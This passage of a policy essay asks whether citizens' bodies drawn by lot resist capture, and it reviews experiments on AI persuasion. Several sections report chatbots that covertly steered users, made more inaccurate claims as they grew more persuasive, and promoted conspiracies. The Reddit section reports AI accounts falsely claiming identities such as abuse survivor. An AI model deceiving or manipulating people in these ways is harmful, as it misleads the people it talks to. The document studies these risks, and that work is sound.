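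In *Against Lottocracy* (2018), Umbers doubts the benefits that advocates promise. *Umbers* (2019), a post about the article on the blog Equality by Lot, quotes it as finding that elections push politicians to perform "at least minimally competently", and that lotteries create no such pressure. Zakaras concedes much of this. He compares citizens drawn by lot to elected officials in their final term, who can ignore the public if they don't mind being unpopular. But he argues that if the citizens could stand for re-election, they would court backers and stop judging as ordinary people would. He relies on what the philosopher Philip Pettit calls indicative representation, in which representatives act as the public would because they are like the public.

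Holding office makes people less like the public. Landa and Pevnick expect randomly chosen lawmakers to vote themselves generous pay and pensions, since they alone would benefit. Members of a body with only a veto can't do that and could profit only by selling their approvals and refusals. A designer who worries about self-dealing therefore has a reason to prefer a veto to full lawmaking power.

The lack of re-election also strengthens the case for secret ballots. Secrecy hinders vote buyers, as in Dal Bó's model, and it sacrifices less accountability in a body drawn by lot than in an elected one, where voters can use a published voting record to remove a politician. Owen and Smith object to secret ballots in a chamber drawn by lot, however, because members could no longer hold one another to account, and the public could do so even less.

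### Who says yes to the invitation

Bagg's claim that nobody can influence the draw is true of the draw itself, but most mini-publics don't simply seat the people drawn. Organisers send out many invitations, and only about 2 to 5 percent of recipients agree to take part. The organisers then choose the final group from these volunteers, using quotas to match the population on traits such as age, sex and place of residence.

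When members are drawn from people who accept an invitation to serve, a group whose followers are unusually willing has an advantage. Suppose 4 percent of ordinary people accept, but a movement with 1 percent of the population gets 80 percent of its followers to accept. Of every 10,000 people invited, 396 ordinary citizens and 80 followers accept. The movement then makes up 17 percent of the volunteers and would expect about 17 seats in a body of 100, instead of one. If 25 members could block a proposal, the movement would start deliberations with about two-thirds of the votes it needed.

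Quotas for age or sex don't stop a movement's followers from being overrepresented among volunteers, since the followers may be of every age and both sexes. Some organisers also balance the group by attitude to the topic, which helps if people answer honestly. Compulsory service would remove the problem. Bagg favours it, as do Owen and Smith, who would exempt people with pressing personal or professional needs. A body that relies on volunteers is more exposed to capture, especially on a subject that a few people care about intensely.

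### Organisers, experts and facilitators

People drawn by lot usually know little about the subject, so somebody has to teach them. Boston Review's *Lottocracy*, a review of a book by the philosopher Alexander Guerrero, asks why an interest that can shape voters' views couldn't shape those of randomly chosen legislators in the same way. Guerrero hopes to address this with a learning phase, in which members hear from experts, advocates and people from the community. That may well correct what members picked up from advertising, but it gives whoever arranges the learning a great deal of influence.

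Elstub and Khoban report in *Citizens' assemblies* that the authority commissioning an assembly usually sets its question, and that the organisers choose the information and speakers. They cite research finding that the information provided changes participants' opinions more than any other part of the process, and that in citizens' assemblies this effect is strongest in the early sessions. One would hope for such changes if participants were learning, so they aren't evidence of manipulation. But selective briefing would act on the part of the process that changes opinions most. Advisory boards with members from different sides usually review the material. Elstub and Khoban consider this review essential but insufficient, because the boards can reproduce the existing balance of power.

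Landa and Pevnick argue that members who leave quickly never learn enough to challenge the permanent staff, who can also delay until a new group arrives. Members who stay longer become more independent of the staff but more valuable to lobbyists, who have time to get to know them. American state legislatures offer a partial parallel. Their new members have more experience than citizens drawn by lot, yet shorter term limits still seem to have shifted power from lower-chamber members to organised interest groups.

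Facilitators, who chair the discussions and decide who speaks next, could influence a body without giving it any information. In 2004 São Tomé and Príncipe, an island state that expected money from oil, held public meetings around the country to discuss its economic priorities. The organisers assigned discussion leaders to the meetings at random, so researchers could separate the leader's influence from that of the place. The leaders had a considerable effect on what the meetings concluded. In a later experiment, moderators who deliberately departed from neutrality were also able to sway participants.

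The leaders in São Tomé were not working for an interest, so the experiment measures how much a leader can influence a group, perhaps without meaning to. These influences may partly cancel out where many groups meet under different leaders, but they can't in a body with just one facilitator.

Money can affect the organisers too. Curato's *New report examines risks to the governance of deliberative assemblies* summarises her study with Lucy Parry, based on 62 interviews with people in the field. Some organisers felt they had to accept projects with too little time or a predetermined outcome, because refusing the contract would have endangered their finances. Some commissioning bodies set very narrow questions or restricted the choice of experts and information. Decisions about experts, agendas and the drafting of reports were often opaque. Other problems Curato names are rigid designs that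 ignore local conditions and a lack of follow-up, which lets authorities disregard an assembly's advice.

These interviews can't show how often such things happen, and the pressure they describe came mostly from the governments that paid for the assemblies. Influence from an outside firm is a different problem, but a firm that has captured a ministry doesn't need to approach any citizens if the ministry writes the assembly's question.

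### A council that always accepted the list

The German-speaking Community of Belgium has tried harder than most governments to design its citizens' bodies to resist capture. In 2019 its parliament set up a permanent citizens' dialogue. Citizens' assemblies of 25 to 50 people, drawn by lot, deliberate on one subject each. A council of 24 former assembly members, also drawn by lot, serves for 18 months, chooses the subjects, and appoints the experts and facilitators. A small secretariat of civil servants handles the administration. The assemblies can only advise, but parliament must discuss their recommendations and give public reasons for rejecting any of them.

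In interviews in the spring of 2023, seventeen people discussed how an interest might capture this system. They were two of its designers, four council members, ten assembly members and one employee of the parliamentary administration. They described threats they could see or imagine, and the interviews uncovered no actual case of capture.

Before an assembly meets, the main risk of capture is in the choice of its subject. The designers gave this choice to a council to keep politicians and officials from controlling it. In practice, council members often willingly followed the more experienced secretariat. An employee of the administration admitted feeling uneasy about how much quiet influence the staff had.

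During the deliberations the council has the formal right to choose the experts, but the secretariat drew up a shortlist and the council adopted it every time. One council member, who met the others only once a month for a small allowance, said it would be very hard to find out if the secretariat had manipulated the selection. The secretariat mostly invited experts from Germany who had no stake in the region. That reduces the risk of local conflicts of interest, but it is a staff habit that the council does not enforce.

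The assemblies used a single facilitator, a private consultant. After participants and visiting academics complained that he steered the discussion too much, the organisers heard all sides and replaced him. This is the best evidence in the case that the checks work, since people without special training noticed a problem and got it fixed. But the fault was obvious, and most of the participants interviewed had never considered that a facilitator might be corrupt. One thought subtle manipulation would be very hard to identify.

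After an assembly finishes, its members can present their recommendations to parliament. Many were tired by then, and those who went were mostly older, highly educated men. The council is responsible for checking what the government does with the recommendations, but it had asked the secretariat to do this instead. Several members trusted politicians to pick the best proposals. The press covered the dialogue's launch widely but then almost stopped reporting on it, so outsiders were unlikely to notice if something went wrong.

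The system relied on a few civil servants whom everybody trusted, apparently with good reason. The seventeen were volunteers in one small community, and people who enjoyed taking part may be slow to suspect their hosts. But even well-meaning staff would have gained power, because citizens with jobs and families didn't want to do the work. Members of most bodies drawn by lot for longer than a few weeks would probably feel the same.

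Mini-publics elsewhere have a clean record, but Owen and Smith suggest that interests may have left them alone largely because they had so little power. They compare them with trial juries, which do have power and have needed laws against tampering. People often cite a citizens' assembly in British Columbia, which spent most of 2004 studying electoral systems, as an example of good work by ordinary people. Landa and Pevnick answer that its subject had no obvious winners and losers in advance, so few interests had a reason to interfere.

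### A jury that refused

In 2016 a royal commission in South Australia recommended that the state pursue plans to store and dispose of other countries' high-level nuclear waste, mainly for the expected income. The premier, Jay Weatherill, appeared to favour the idea, and his government convened a citizens' jury of about 350 people to consider it. That November, two-thirds of the jurors rejected the plan under any circumstances. They doubted the economic forecasts, did not trust the government to manage the project, and thought that Aboriginal people had not consented. The government later dropped the plan.

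The jury's briefing was disputed throughout. It started from the commission's own report, and opponents of the dump complained that this tilted the process toward approval. The jurors came to agree in part, and wrote that the commission's economic findings rested on unsubstantiated assumptions. Unlike the judge in the persuasion model, who can only work out what the evidence implies, they could question its quality, because they heard from critics of the forecasts.

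If a simple majority had been enough for a veto, supporters would have needed to change nearly 60 jurors' minds to prevent one. A convenor's preference and a favourable opening report don't guarantee the result.

It is harder to say that the jury resisted capture in general. Organised opponents of nuclear waste also wanted rejection, so the outcome alone can't show whether the jurors were independent of both sides or found one side more persuasive. The plan was also famous, frightening to many people and fiercely contested. An interest seeking approval for something dull, with no opponents in the room, would have had an easier time.

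### Is a yes-or-no veto a narrow enough task?

Bagg agrees with Landa and Pevnick that randomly chosen citizens who made laws would depend too heavily on the people who trained them. Laws can cover any subject and affect one another, so members would need years of preparation, which would expose them to the same influences as career politicians. But he thinks citizens drawn by lot could resist capture better than officials if they had a small, well-defined oversight job.

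His main example is a citizen oversight jury, which would meet for days or weeks to decide whether officials had favoured a private party over the public in a particular ruling, such as a defence contract or a merger approval. Opponents and defenders of the ruling would each present their case, as in a trial, and the law would set the standard of proof in advance. The jury might overturn the ruling or send it on for further review. The jurors would learn most of what they needed from two openly partisan sides, so no supposedly neutral teacher would have much control over them. The weak point is that one side may be able to afford far better advocates than the other.

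A veto looks like a job of this kind, since members only have to say yes or no. Sutherland's *What Sortition Can and Cannot Do* argues that bodies drawn by lot are suited only to giving a collective judgment. The Athenian boards that reviewed laws worked this way, hearing both sides and then voting without discussion. Bagg grants that a chamber that can only approve or reject bills is better than one that writes them, but says its task is still complex and open-ended, because nobody can judge one policy without knowing how it fits with the others.

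The risk of capture depends on how much a member must learn before she can answer, which can differ greatly even among yes-or-no questions. A juror can answer "Did the mayor's brother own the company that won the contract?" from a few documents, and each side has every reason to point out the documents that the other left out. To answer "Is this budget good for the town?", she would need to know what else the money could have paid for, and whoever teaches her that can leave things out without anyone noticing.

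A veto also has limits that don't depend on the members' competence. Landa and Pevnick observe that the elected house only has to offer something slightly better than the status quo to win approval. Suppose one road plan would be worth 10 to the public, and another 1 to the public and 9 to a contractor. If the house proposes the contractor's plan, honest citizens who compare it with having no road will approve it. They could reject it and hope for the better plan, but only if they know that plan exists and believe the house would propose it next.

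Owen and Smith suggest thresholds that allow such a second attempt. In one version, a bill needs 60 percent support from the citizens to pass, fails below 40 percent, and goes back to the elected house in between. In a panel of 200, an interest opposed to a bill would need 81 members to send it back and 121 to kill it, while supporters would need 120 to pass it. Delay is easier to get than a final decision either way. That is a drawback, and Bagg's most serious worry about his own proposal is that every extra body with a veto helps those who benefit from the status quo to block reform.

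An unassisted body reviewing an AI-advised majority's conclusions about humanity's long-term future would face an extremely open-ended question. Its members would need long preparation, and the people who prepared them would have great influence over the answer. Citizens drawn by lot would be better placed to decide narrower questions, such as whether the majority's advisers had withheld evidence or whether serious objections had been heard. With that narrower mandate, however, the body would have to let through a mistaken conclusion if the majority had reached it honestly.

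## How much can AI add to an interest's power to persuade?

To persuade someone, a message must first reach them (exposure) and then change their mind (acceptance). In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) counted both steps when they compared the cost of persuading a voter by chatbot with the cost of ordinary campaigning. Most experiments on AI measure only acceptance, because the researchers pay people to sit through the conversation. On acceptance alone, AI systems now outperform professional persuaders.

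### AI against debating champions

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants, not counting the human persuaders. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in a text chat with a partner who argued for it, and rated it again. The partner was either a person or one of several leading AI systems, and the researchers didn't tell participants which. A control group instead chatted with an AI system about something other than politics. A typical conversation had six exchanges and lasted 14 minutes.

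Some of the human persuaders were the top performers among 1,154 entrants in a persuasion tournament. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the proposals everyone would argue for, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations on the job.

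AI moved opinion by about 13 points on average. The table shows how far the people moved it, compared with the control group.

| Persuaders | Points they moved opinion | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

An interest facing members who lean toward a veto needs some of them to change sides, so the results for opponents matter most to it. Among participants who began opposed to the proposal, 48 percent of those who talked to AI ended up supporting it, against 24 to 34 percent of those who talked to people. AI's lead over human persuaders was slightly smaller among participants who knew more about the issue (5.4 points) than among those who knew less (7.0 points).

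Hackenburg and colleagues then gave 43 of the debaters eight hours with a coaching tool, which let them talk to the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, and see what it would have written at any point in their own earlier conversations. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made about 50% more claims, but they moved opinion by only 1.0 point more, which could easily be chance. Their deficit shrank from 6.0 points to 4.1, measured against the AI conversations from the same experiment rather than the pooled figure in the table. The best individual, coached or not, had an estimated effect 4 points below AI's average.

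The fourth experiment measured donations instead of opinions. Participants had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. The researchers compared AI with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for that charity. The canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and AI increased it by 21.3 pence. The researchers told the AI to explain what a donation would achieve, because earlier work had found that conversations packed with information change people's opinions more than their actions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also found sizeable effects on political behaviour.

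Persuasion may have less effect when people stand to give up more than a pound, or when they get advice instead of a sales pitch. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another person, and some with nobody. Neither kind of advice changed what people chose.

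### Why the AI systems won

The debaters took about 95 seconds per reply and averaged 54 words, while the AI systems replied within a second and averaged 294 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues held some of the AI systems to roughly the debaters' length and pace, AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero.

The slower AI systems made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Participants' ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much they had learned both fell by about 12 points. Their ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood fell a little over half as much, so the limit mostly made the conversations less informative rather than less pleasant. Across 13 groups of conversations, some with people and some with AI, the average number of checkable claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in how far opinion moved. After controlling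 for that number, the researchers detected no difference between claims from people and claims from AI systems.

The claims did not have to be true to persuade. The total number of claims, true and false, predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also very poor at noticing falsehoods. Whether they thought a partner had made things up had almost no relation to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate.

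These results don't show that each extra claim persuades. Hackenburg and colleagues mention two other possibilities. A longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that moves a particular listener, or people may treat a long list as a sign of a strong case. Other evidence suggests that the number of claims matters less once it is high enough. In *Just the Facts* (2026), AI systems tried to talk people out of conspiracy theories. Telling the AI to be brief halved the length of its side of the conversation and cut its claims from about 26 to 18, without detectably weakening the effect. When the AI could not use facts at all, only 5.7 percent of initial believers ended up doubting the theory, compared with 16.5 percent when it could. The two findings are compatible, since a cut from 37 claims to 12 is much deeper than one from 26 to 18, and the slower AI systems also kept people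 waiting for a reply.

An AI system did as well as a coached debating champion even when it worked at human speed. An interest can hire only a few champions, but it can run as many copies of the system as it can pay for.

### How an interest could make an AI system more persuasive

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 AI models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. They wanted to know what makes AI persuasive, and in particular whether the owners of the largest models would have a great advantage.

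Larger models were modestly more persuasive. A tenfold increase in the computing power used for a model's initial training was associated with about 1.6 more points of persuasion. Two versions of GPT-4o differed by 3.5 points because of what OpenAI did to the model after initial training. The researchers built a second model to predict how persuasive a reply would be. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one with the highest score. This added 2.3 points to the 7.3 that freely downloadable models achieved without it, so an interest without access to the best commercial systems could still make up some of the gap.

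The instructions given to the AI mattered too. The study compared a bare instruction to be as persuasive as possible with instructions to use several strategies from research on persuasion, such as telling stories or appealing to the listener's moral values. An instruction to concentrate on facts and evidence worked best and was 2.3 points more persuasive than the bare instruction.

Researchers checked 466,769 claims and found that the methods that made the models more persuasive also systematically made them less accurate. Perhaps a model told to produce more and more facts runs out of accurate ones. An interest that cares only about the decision has little reason to avoid inaccurate claims unless someone checks them before the vote.

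Telling a model to rely on information doesn't always make it more persuasive. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) gave newer models the same instruction to do so and found no overall gain. It made Anthropic's and xAI's models slightly more persuasive and OpenAI's less. GPT-4.1 moved 17.1 percent of people to the side it argued for with a plain instruction, and 12.7 percent when told to rely on information. All the models still did better than political advertising. A conversation with AI raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower in-state tuition fees at state colleges by 20.3 percentage points, while a short video of a human advocate raised it by 13.5. The comparison slightly favors the AI, because the video lasted a minute at most and the advocate could not respond to viewers.

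An interest might also use AI to spread falsehoods. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk with an AI about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. AI systems that argued against the theory lowered belief in it, but those that argued for it also raised belief substantially, and participants trusted the AI systems that argued for it more. Telling the models to use only accurate information greatly reduced their ability to promote conspiracies. GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them.

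That is reassuring about conspiracy theories, where the facts mostly point one way. But there are plenty of true things to say on both sides of whether a town should build a bridge. An AI system could follow an accuracy rule and still brief selectively, mentioning every fact in favour of the bridge and leaving out the doubts about its foundations. An interest that ran its own model could also drop the rule.

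### Does it help to know the listener?

Experiments give little support to the common fear that AI will find each person's weak spot. *The levers of political persuasion* tested three ways of tailoring arguments to participants. The most detailed gave the model the participant's own explanation of their opinion and nine facts about them, such as age and party. Tailoring added 0.43 points on average to an effect of 8.5.

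An older American experiment, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), had similar results. It used GPT-4 to argue about immigration and about teachers' political views in the classroom. Some participants read a generic message, others read one written for them personally, and others had a six-turn conversation. Each version moved opinion by 2.5 to 4 points, and none was clearly more persuasive than the others. This partly conflicts with *The levers of political persuasion*, which found conversation 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a single written message. But with effects this small, that advantage would be only about 1 or 2 points, and the American experiment could reliably detect only differences of 2 points or more, so the two studies disagree less than they seem to.

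Other researchers have found larger gains from tailoring. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) cite work in which messages written to match a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive. They suggest the results may differ because researchers define tailoring differently.

None of this evidence tests messages tailored to what an interest could learn about a named official. A councillor has a voting record, years of speeches and perhaps a well-known grievance, which give an interest much more to use than a stranger's age and party. Tailoring might work better on a councillor, or it might work worse, since a councillor who has defended a position in public for ten years has reasons to stick to it.

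### How long does the effect last?

In September 2026 Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues followed up with participants from their experiments. In the three experiments on opinion, 2,782 participants rated the same proposals again five to ten months after their conversations. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9 points, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to detect. In the donation experiment, neither the AI's effect nor the canvassers' was detectable after about four and a half months.

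The persuasive effect probably fades quickly at first. *The levers of political persuasion* found that between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. An interest would therefore want its conversations to happen shortly before the decision. Waiting several months between hearing everyone and voting gives a body some protection, but a jury that retires the same afternoon has almost none.

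AI may also be better at planting doubt than at building conviction. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, AI systems were told to either strengthen or weaken people's views on subjects such as housing and immigration. They reliably reduced people's confidence in their opinions for up to 21 days, but did not increase it. Doubt alone can serve an interest, because a member too unsure to vote helps whichever side the voting rule favours by default.

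### Eight weeks of quiet steering

In the studies described so far, every participant had agreed to a conversation about politics. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested AI persuasion in a setting closer to ordinary life in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. One group's chatbot secretly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. A second group had an unmodified chatbot. A third group had the unmodified chatbot, followed by a single conversation in which AI openly tried to persuade them.

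Eight weeks of covert steering moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for the single open conversation. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into an argument.

The 1-point effect therefore reflects how much people were exposed to the chatbot's arguments more than how readily they accepted them. Few people ask a chatbot about economic policy in a normal week, so it may have had few chances to argue. Someone with a duty to study the policy would presumably ask about it far more often, and the experiment didn't measure how much covert steering would move that person.

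Chatbots may also influence people without anyone intending it, though the evidence conflicts. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) found that spoken conversations with AI shifted opinions even when the AI had no instruction to persuade. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found no detectable effect from unsteered models, but a large one from models instructed to argue a side.

Knowing that one's partner is an AI offers little protection against persuasion. In *Just the Facts*, participants who knew that the AI would try to persuade them changed their minds about as much as the others, although *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) suggests that brief teaching does help. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) found that people gave way more easily to a partner they believed to be AI. AI wrote all the replies, but half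 the participants thought a person had written them. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less, apparently because they saw no point in trying to change its mind. The topics were minor, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening, so people may defend themselves better when more is at stake.

The closest case to AI taking part in a real deliberation happened on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. Researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts there between November 2024 and March 2025. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed the 1,532 comments that Reddit later released. The AI claimed an identity in 43 percent of them, sometimes as a trauma counsellor or a survivor of abuse, and appealed to personal experience it couldn't have had in 65 percent. Several accounts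 received the mark that users give to someone who has changed their mind. But we can't tell from the released comments how many minds a human writer would have changed in the same threads.

Members who meet in person would know that their colleagues are real, but they could be less sure whether everyone who writes to them is a real person.

### From paid volunteers to members of a body

Almost all of this evidence comes from paid volunteers who talked alone with a chatbot. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues note that their persuaders were strangers to the participants, whereas people often hear arguments from someone they know and trust. The conversations were also in writing, and human persuaders may do better against AI face to face, for example in a courtroom. The researchers add that two well-designed studies found little benefit from adding video to a persuasive message or from adding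 good listening to a video conversation.

The volunteers also heard only one side. The comparison with debaters set people's ratings of a proposal right after 15 minutes with an advocate against the ratings of people who had chatted about something else. Members of a citizens' jury or a council would normally hear the opponents as well, and then each other. Some of the 13 points would surely disappear if the other side had an equally good AI system, but the gap between the sides might widen if only one could afford it.

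Effects also vary with the subject and the country. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the model Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India on questions of public policy, finance and health. They compared its conversations with a fixed set of information cards that leaned the same way, rather than with a neutral control. The model changed beliefs and behaviour, by amounts that differed between subjects and between countries. It did not consistently succeed more often where it used manipulative tactics more often. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* describes an experiment before the 2024 US presidential election in which a six-minute conversation moved support for a candidate by nearly 4 points on a 100-point scale. That is much less than the 13 points for British policy proposals, perhaps because most Americans had already made up their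 minds about both candidates.

Some writers doubt that the laboratory results matter much in practice. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that it may be hard to turn an ability to persuade into meaningful influence. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, asks why nobody can point to a real campaign that AI has won, when every party and intelligence agency has access to the technology. Tadepalli's argument is good for elections, where pollsters would probably notice a large and sudden shift, but weaker for small bodies. Nobody polls a council of nine, and a member persuaded with AI's help would look like any other member who had changed her mind.

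### Letters, comments and calls to officials

Interests already aim machine-written messages at officials, although the best-known case is less clear than the headlines suggested. In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for 17 million people around Los Angeles, voted on rules that would have charged a fee on new gas furnaces and water heaters. Such proposals usually attract a handful of comments, but the board received more than 20,000 against these. The board rejected the rules by seven votes to five, so they would have passed if two members had changed sides.

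The comments came through CiviClick, a company that called itself the first and best AI-powered platform for grassroots advocacy. According to *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a Los Angeles Times investigation republished by Government Technology, a public affairs consultant, Matt Klink, organised the campaign. Klink is a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of the region's gas utility. According to Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*, the district's staff wrote to 172 people whose names appeared on comments. Five answered, and three of them knew nothing about the message sent in their name. One email thanked the agency's chief for opposing a rule his staff had written. A district spokesperson later told Planning Magazine that an internal review of the emails' language and metadata had found them suspect.

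Nobody has shown that AI wrote the messages. CiviClick's chief executive told Takemura that the company had not used its AI tools in this campaign, and anyone can forge names without AI. AI would add variety. Officials learned long ago to discount identical form letters, and CiviClick's website offered AI help in writing individual ones. It is also unclear whether AI was used in a campaign against air-quality rules around San Francisco. Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) reports that the campaign's organisers sent at least ten emails in people's names without their consent. The group behind the campaign used a company that advertises AI but says it did not use AI in this campaign, according to Star-Telegram's *Los Angeles Times commentary correction*.

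It is also unclear whether the comments changed the result. Klink said that the platform "made the ultimate difference", but consultants have an interest in saying so. People inside the agency told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the board. But about 250 people had also joined the meeting, in person or online, nearly 40 local governments opposed the rules, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to sue. Floodlight's *California board hits pause on plan to phase out gas appliances* reported that board members cited the cost to owners and the strain on the electricity grid. The Orange County Board of Supervisors' *The People finally win with latest AQMD ruling* (2025) credited the speakers at the meeting.

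Unlike the arguments in the experiments, fake comments work mainly by misleading officials about public opinion. A board member who reads twenty thousand letters, or just hears the number, learns mostly about what voters seem to want, not about gas heaters. If the letters are forged, her impression of voters is false. Forgery therefore goes beyond selective briefing, in which every item may be true. It should have much less effect on members chosen by lot, who don't need anybody's vote.

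Officials could not easily recognise machine-written letters even when the technology was crude. In an experiment published in 2023, the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent more than 7,000 US state legislators about 32,000 emails, some written by people and the rest by GPT-3, a model from 2020. The reply rate for GPT-3's emails was less than two percentage points lower. A reply shows only that the office thought the email came from a constituent, and the experiment did not measure votes.

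Instead of making an argument, an impostor can pose as someone an official already trusts. In September 2024 Ben Cardin, who then chaired the US Senate's foreign relations committee, joined a video call with a man who looked and sounded like Ukraine's former foreign minister, Dmytro Kuleba. Cardin ended the call when the man began to press him with odd political questions, including whether he supported firing long-range missiles into Russia. In the summer of 2025 somebody used AI to imitate the voice and writing style of Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, in messages to three foreign ministers, a state governor and a member of Congress. American officials said the attempts had failed and were not very sophisticated. As with bribery, failed attempts are the most likely to become public.

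## Is a small unassisted body easier to steer than the public?

Anyone who wants a particular decision can try to persuade either the members of the body that will make it or the public. The public is hard to reach because thousands of other messages compete for its attention. Members of a sitting body have to listen, and they vote soon afterwards. But the body can insist on hearing both sides, and its members can argue with one another before they decide.

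### The price of a conversation

The number of people an interest persuades is the number it reaches multiplied by the effect on each. Chen and colleagues measured both factors, exposure and acceptance. To measure acceptance, they paid people to talk to a chatbot or watch a campaign video. In one experiment, the chatbot increased support for lower college fees for illegal immigrants. The increase was about 13 percentage points immediately afterwards and about 5 points five weeks later. A video of a teacher who supported the policy was equally effective.

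They then looked for people who would talk to the chatbot outside an experiment. About $200 of advertising on Meta's platforms produced 55 conversations. Offering people $1 to take part made each conversation cheaper, and recruiting on Prolific, a website for paid survey-takers, made it cheaper still. Each conversation cost between $2.39 and $3.68, including about 5 cents to run the AI. If the lasting effect is 5 points, an interest needs 20 conversations to gain one supporter, or $48 to $74 per persuaded voter. Chen and colleagues put the cost of ordinary campaign advertising at $100 per persuaded voter.

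That comparison depends heavily on an assumption about how much of a video's effect would survive if people saw it as an ordinary YouTube advertisement. Twelve experts gave a median estimate of 14 percent and a lowest estimate of 1 percent. Chen and colleagues used the lowest, while assuming that the chatbot would keep its whole effect. At the median estimate, advertising would cost only about $7 per persuaded voter, which is less than AI.

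The chatbots were also old models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and they persuaded no better than the videos. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks*, Chen and colleagues found that newer models from 2025 raised opposition to a $15 minimum wage by 13.6 points, against an estimated 5.9 for an advertisement. Each conversation is probably more persuasive now than in the 2025 estimate, but a better model doesn't make strangers more willing to start one. Of the 8,253 people who saw the Meta advertisement offering $1, fewer than 1 percent had a conversation in which they wrote at least two messages. Chen and colleagues estimated that showing the advertisement to 130 million Americans would gain about 57,000 votes.

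Campaigns in the 2026 US midterm elections ran into the same obstacle. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes AI agents that can hold thousands of text conversations with voters in a day, but Tadepalli reports that only 1.7 percent of the voters one campaign targeted this way replied. Campaigns also spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, with Republicans buying about 90 percent of them, yet the polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races. Many things besides advertising cause polling errors, so the reply rate is the better evidence. The low rate fits the argument in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* that researchers pay too little attention to how many people a message reaches.

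A sitting body removes most of this obstacle. At 5 cents per conversation, an AI advocate could talk to all 100 members of a citizens' assembly for $5. The interested party needs access to the members, which the organisers can refuse.

### One hundred members or fifty million voters

Suppose that 60 percent of a public of 50 million oppose a proposal, and that organisers draw 100 people from it by lot. It takes 51 of their votes to block the proposal. A fair draw usually produces about 60 opponents, so the chance of a veto is about 97 percent.

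Now suppose an interest that favours the proposal sends an AI advocate to every member shortly before the vote, and nobody argues the other side. The advocate lowers support for a veto by 13 percentage points, the average effect that Hackenburg and colleagues measured in their contests between AI and human persuaders. Each member then has a 47 percent chance of voting for a veto, and the chance of a majority veto falls to about 24 percent.

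If the public decided the matter in a referendum, the interest would have to move opinion by 10 points, from 60 percent to 50. With the same 13-point effect, it would have to reach 77 percent of voters, or about 38.5 million people, shortly before polling day. Multiplying 38.5 million by the price of a conversation gives $92 million to $142 million. Multiplying 5 million persuaded voters by $48 to $74 gives $240 million to $370 million, but this estimate is less suitable for conversations just before the vote because it uses the 5-point effect that remains after five weeks. With a 5-point effect, even a conversation with every voter would not move opinion by 10 points.

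A large company or a state could afford either sum. Finding 38.5 million willing people would be harder. If the public responded to an advertisement at the rate Chen and colleagues saw, showing it to all 50 million people would produce about 440,000 conversations and move opinion by about a tenth of a point.

Partial success also helps the interest more in a small body than in a referendum. If it shifts support by only 5 points, it still loses the referendum by 55 to 45, but in the body of 100 the same shift lowers the probability of a veto from 97 percent to 82 percent. Luck plays a larger part in a body of nine, five of whom can block. The probability of a veto there starts at 73 percent, and a 13-point shift lowers it to 43 percent.

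The voting threshold can matter more than the number of members. If 34 votes out of 100 are enough for a veto, the same 13-point shift leaves the chance of a veto above 99 percent. But the low threshold helps an interest that wants to block something popular. If only 20 percent of members would naturally veto a proposal, a 13-point shift against it raises the chance of a veto from less than 0.1 percent to about 45 percent.

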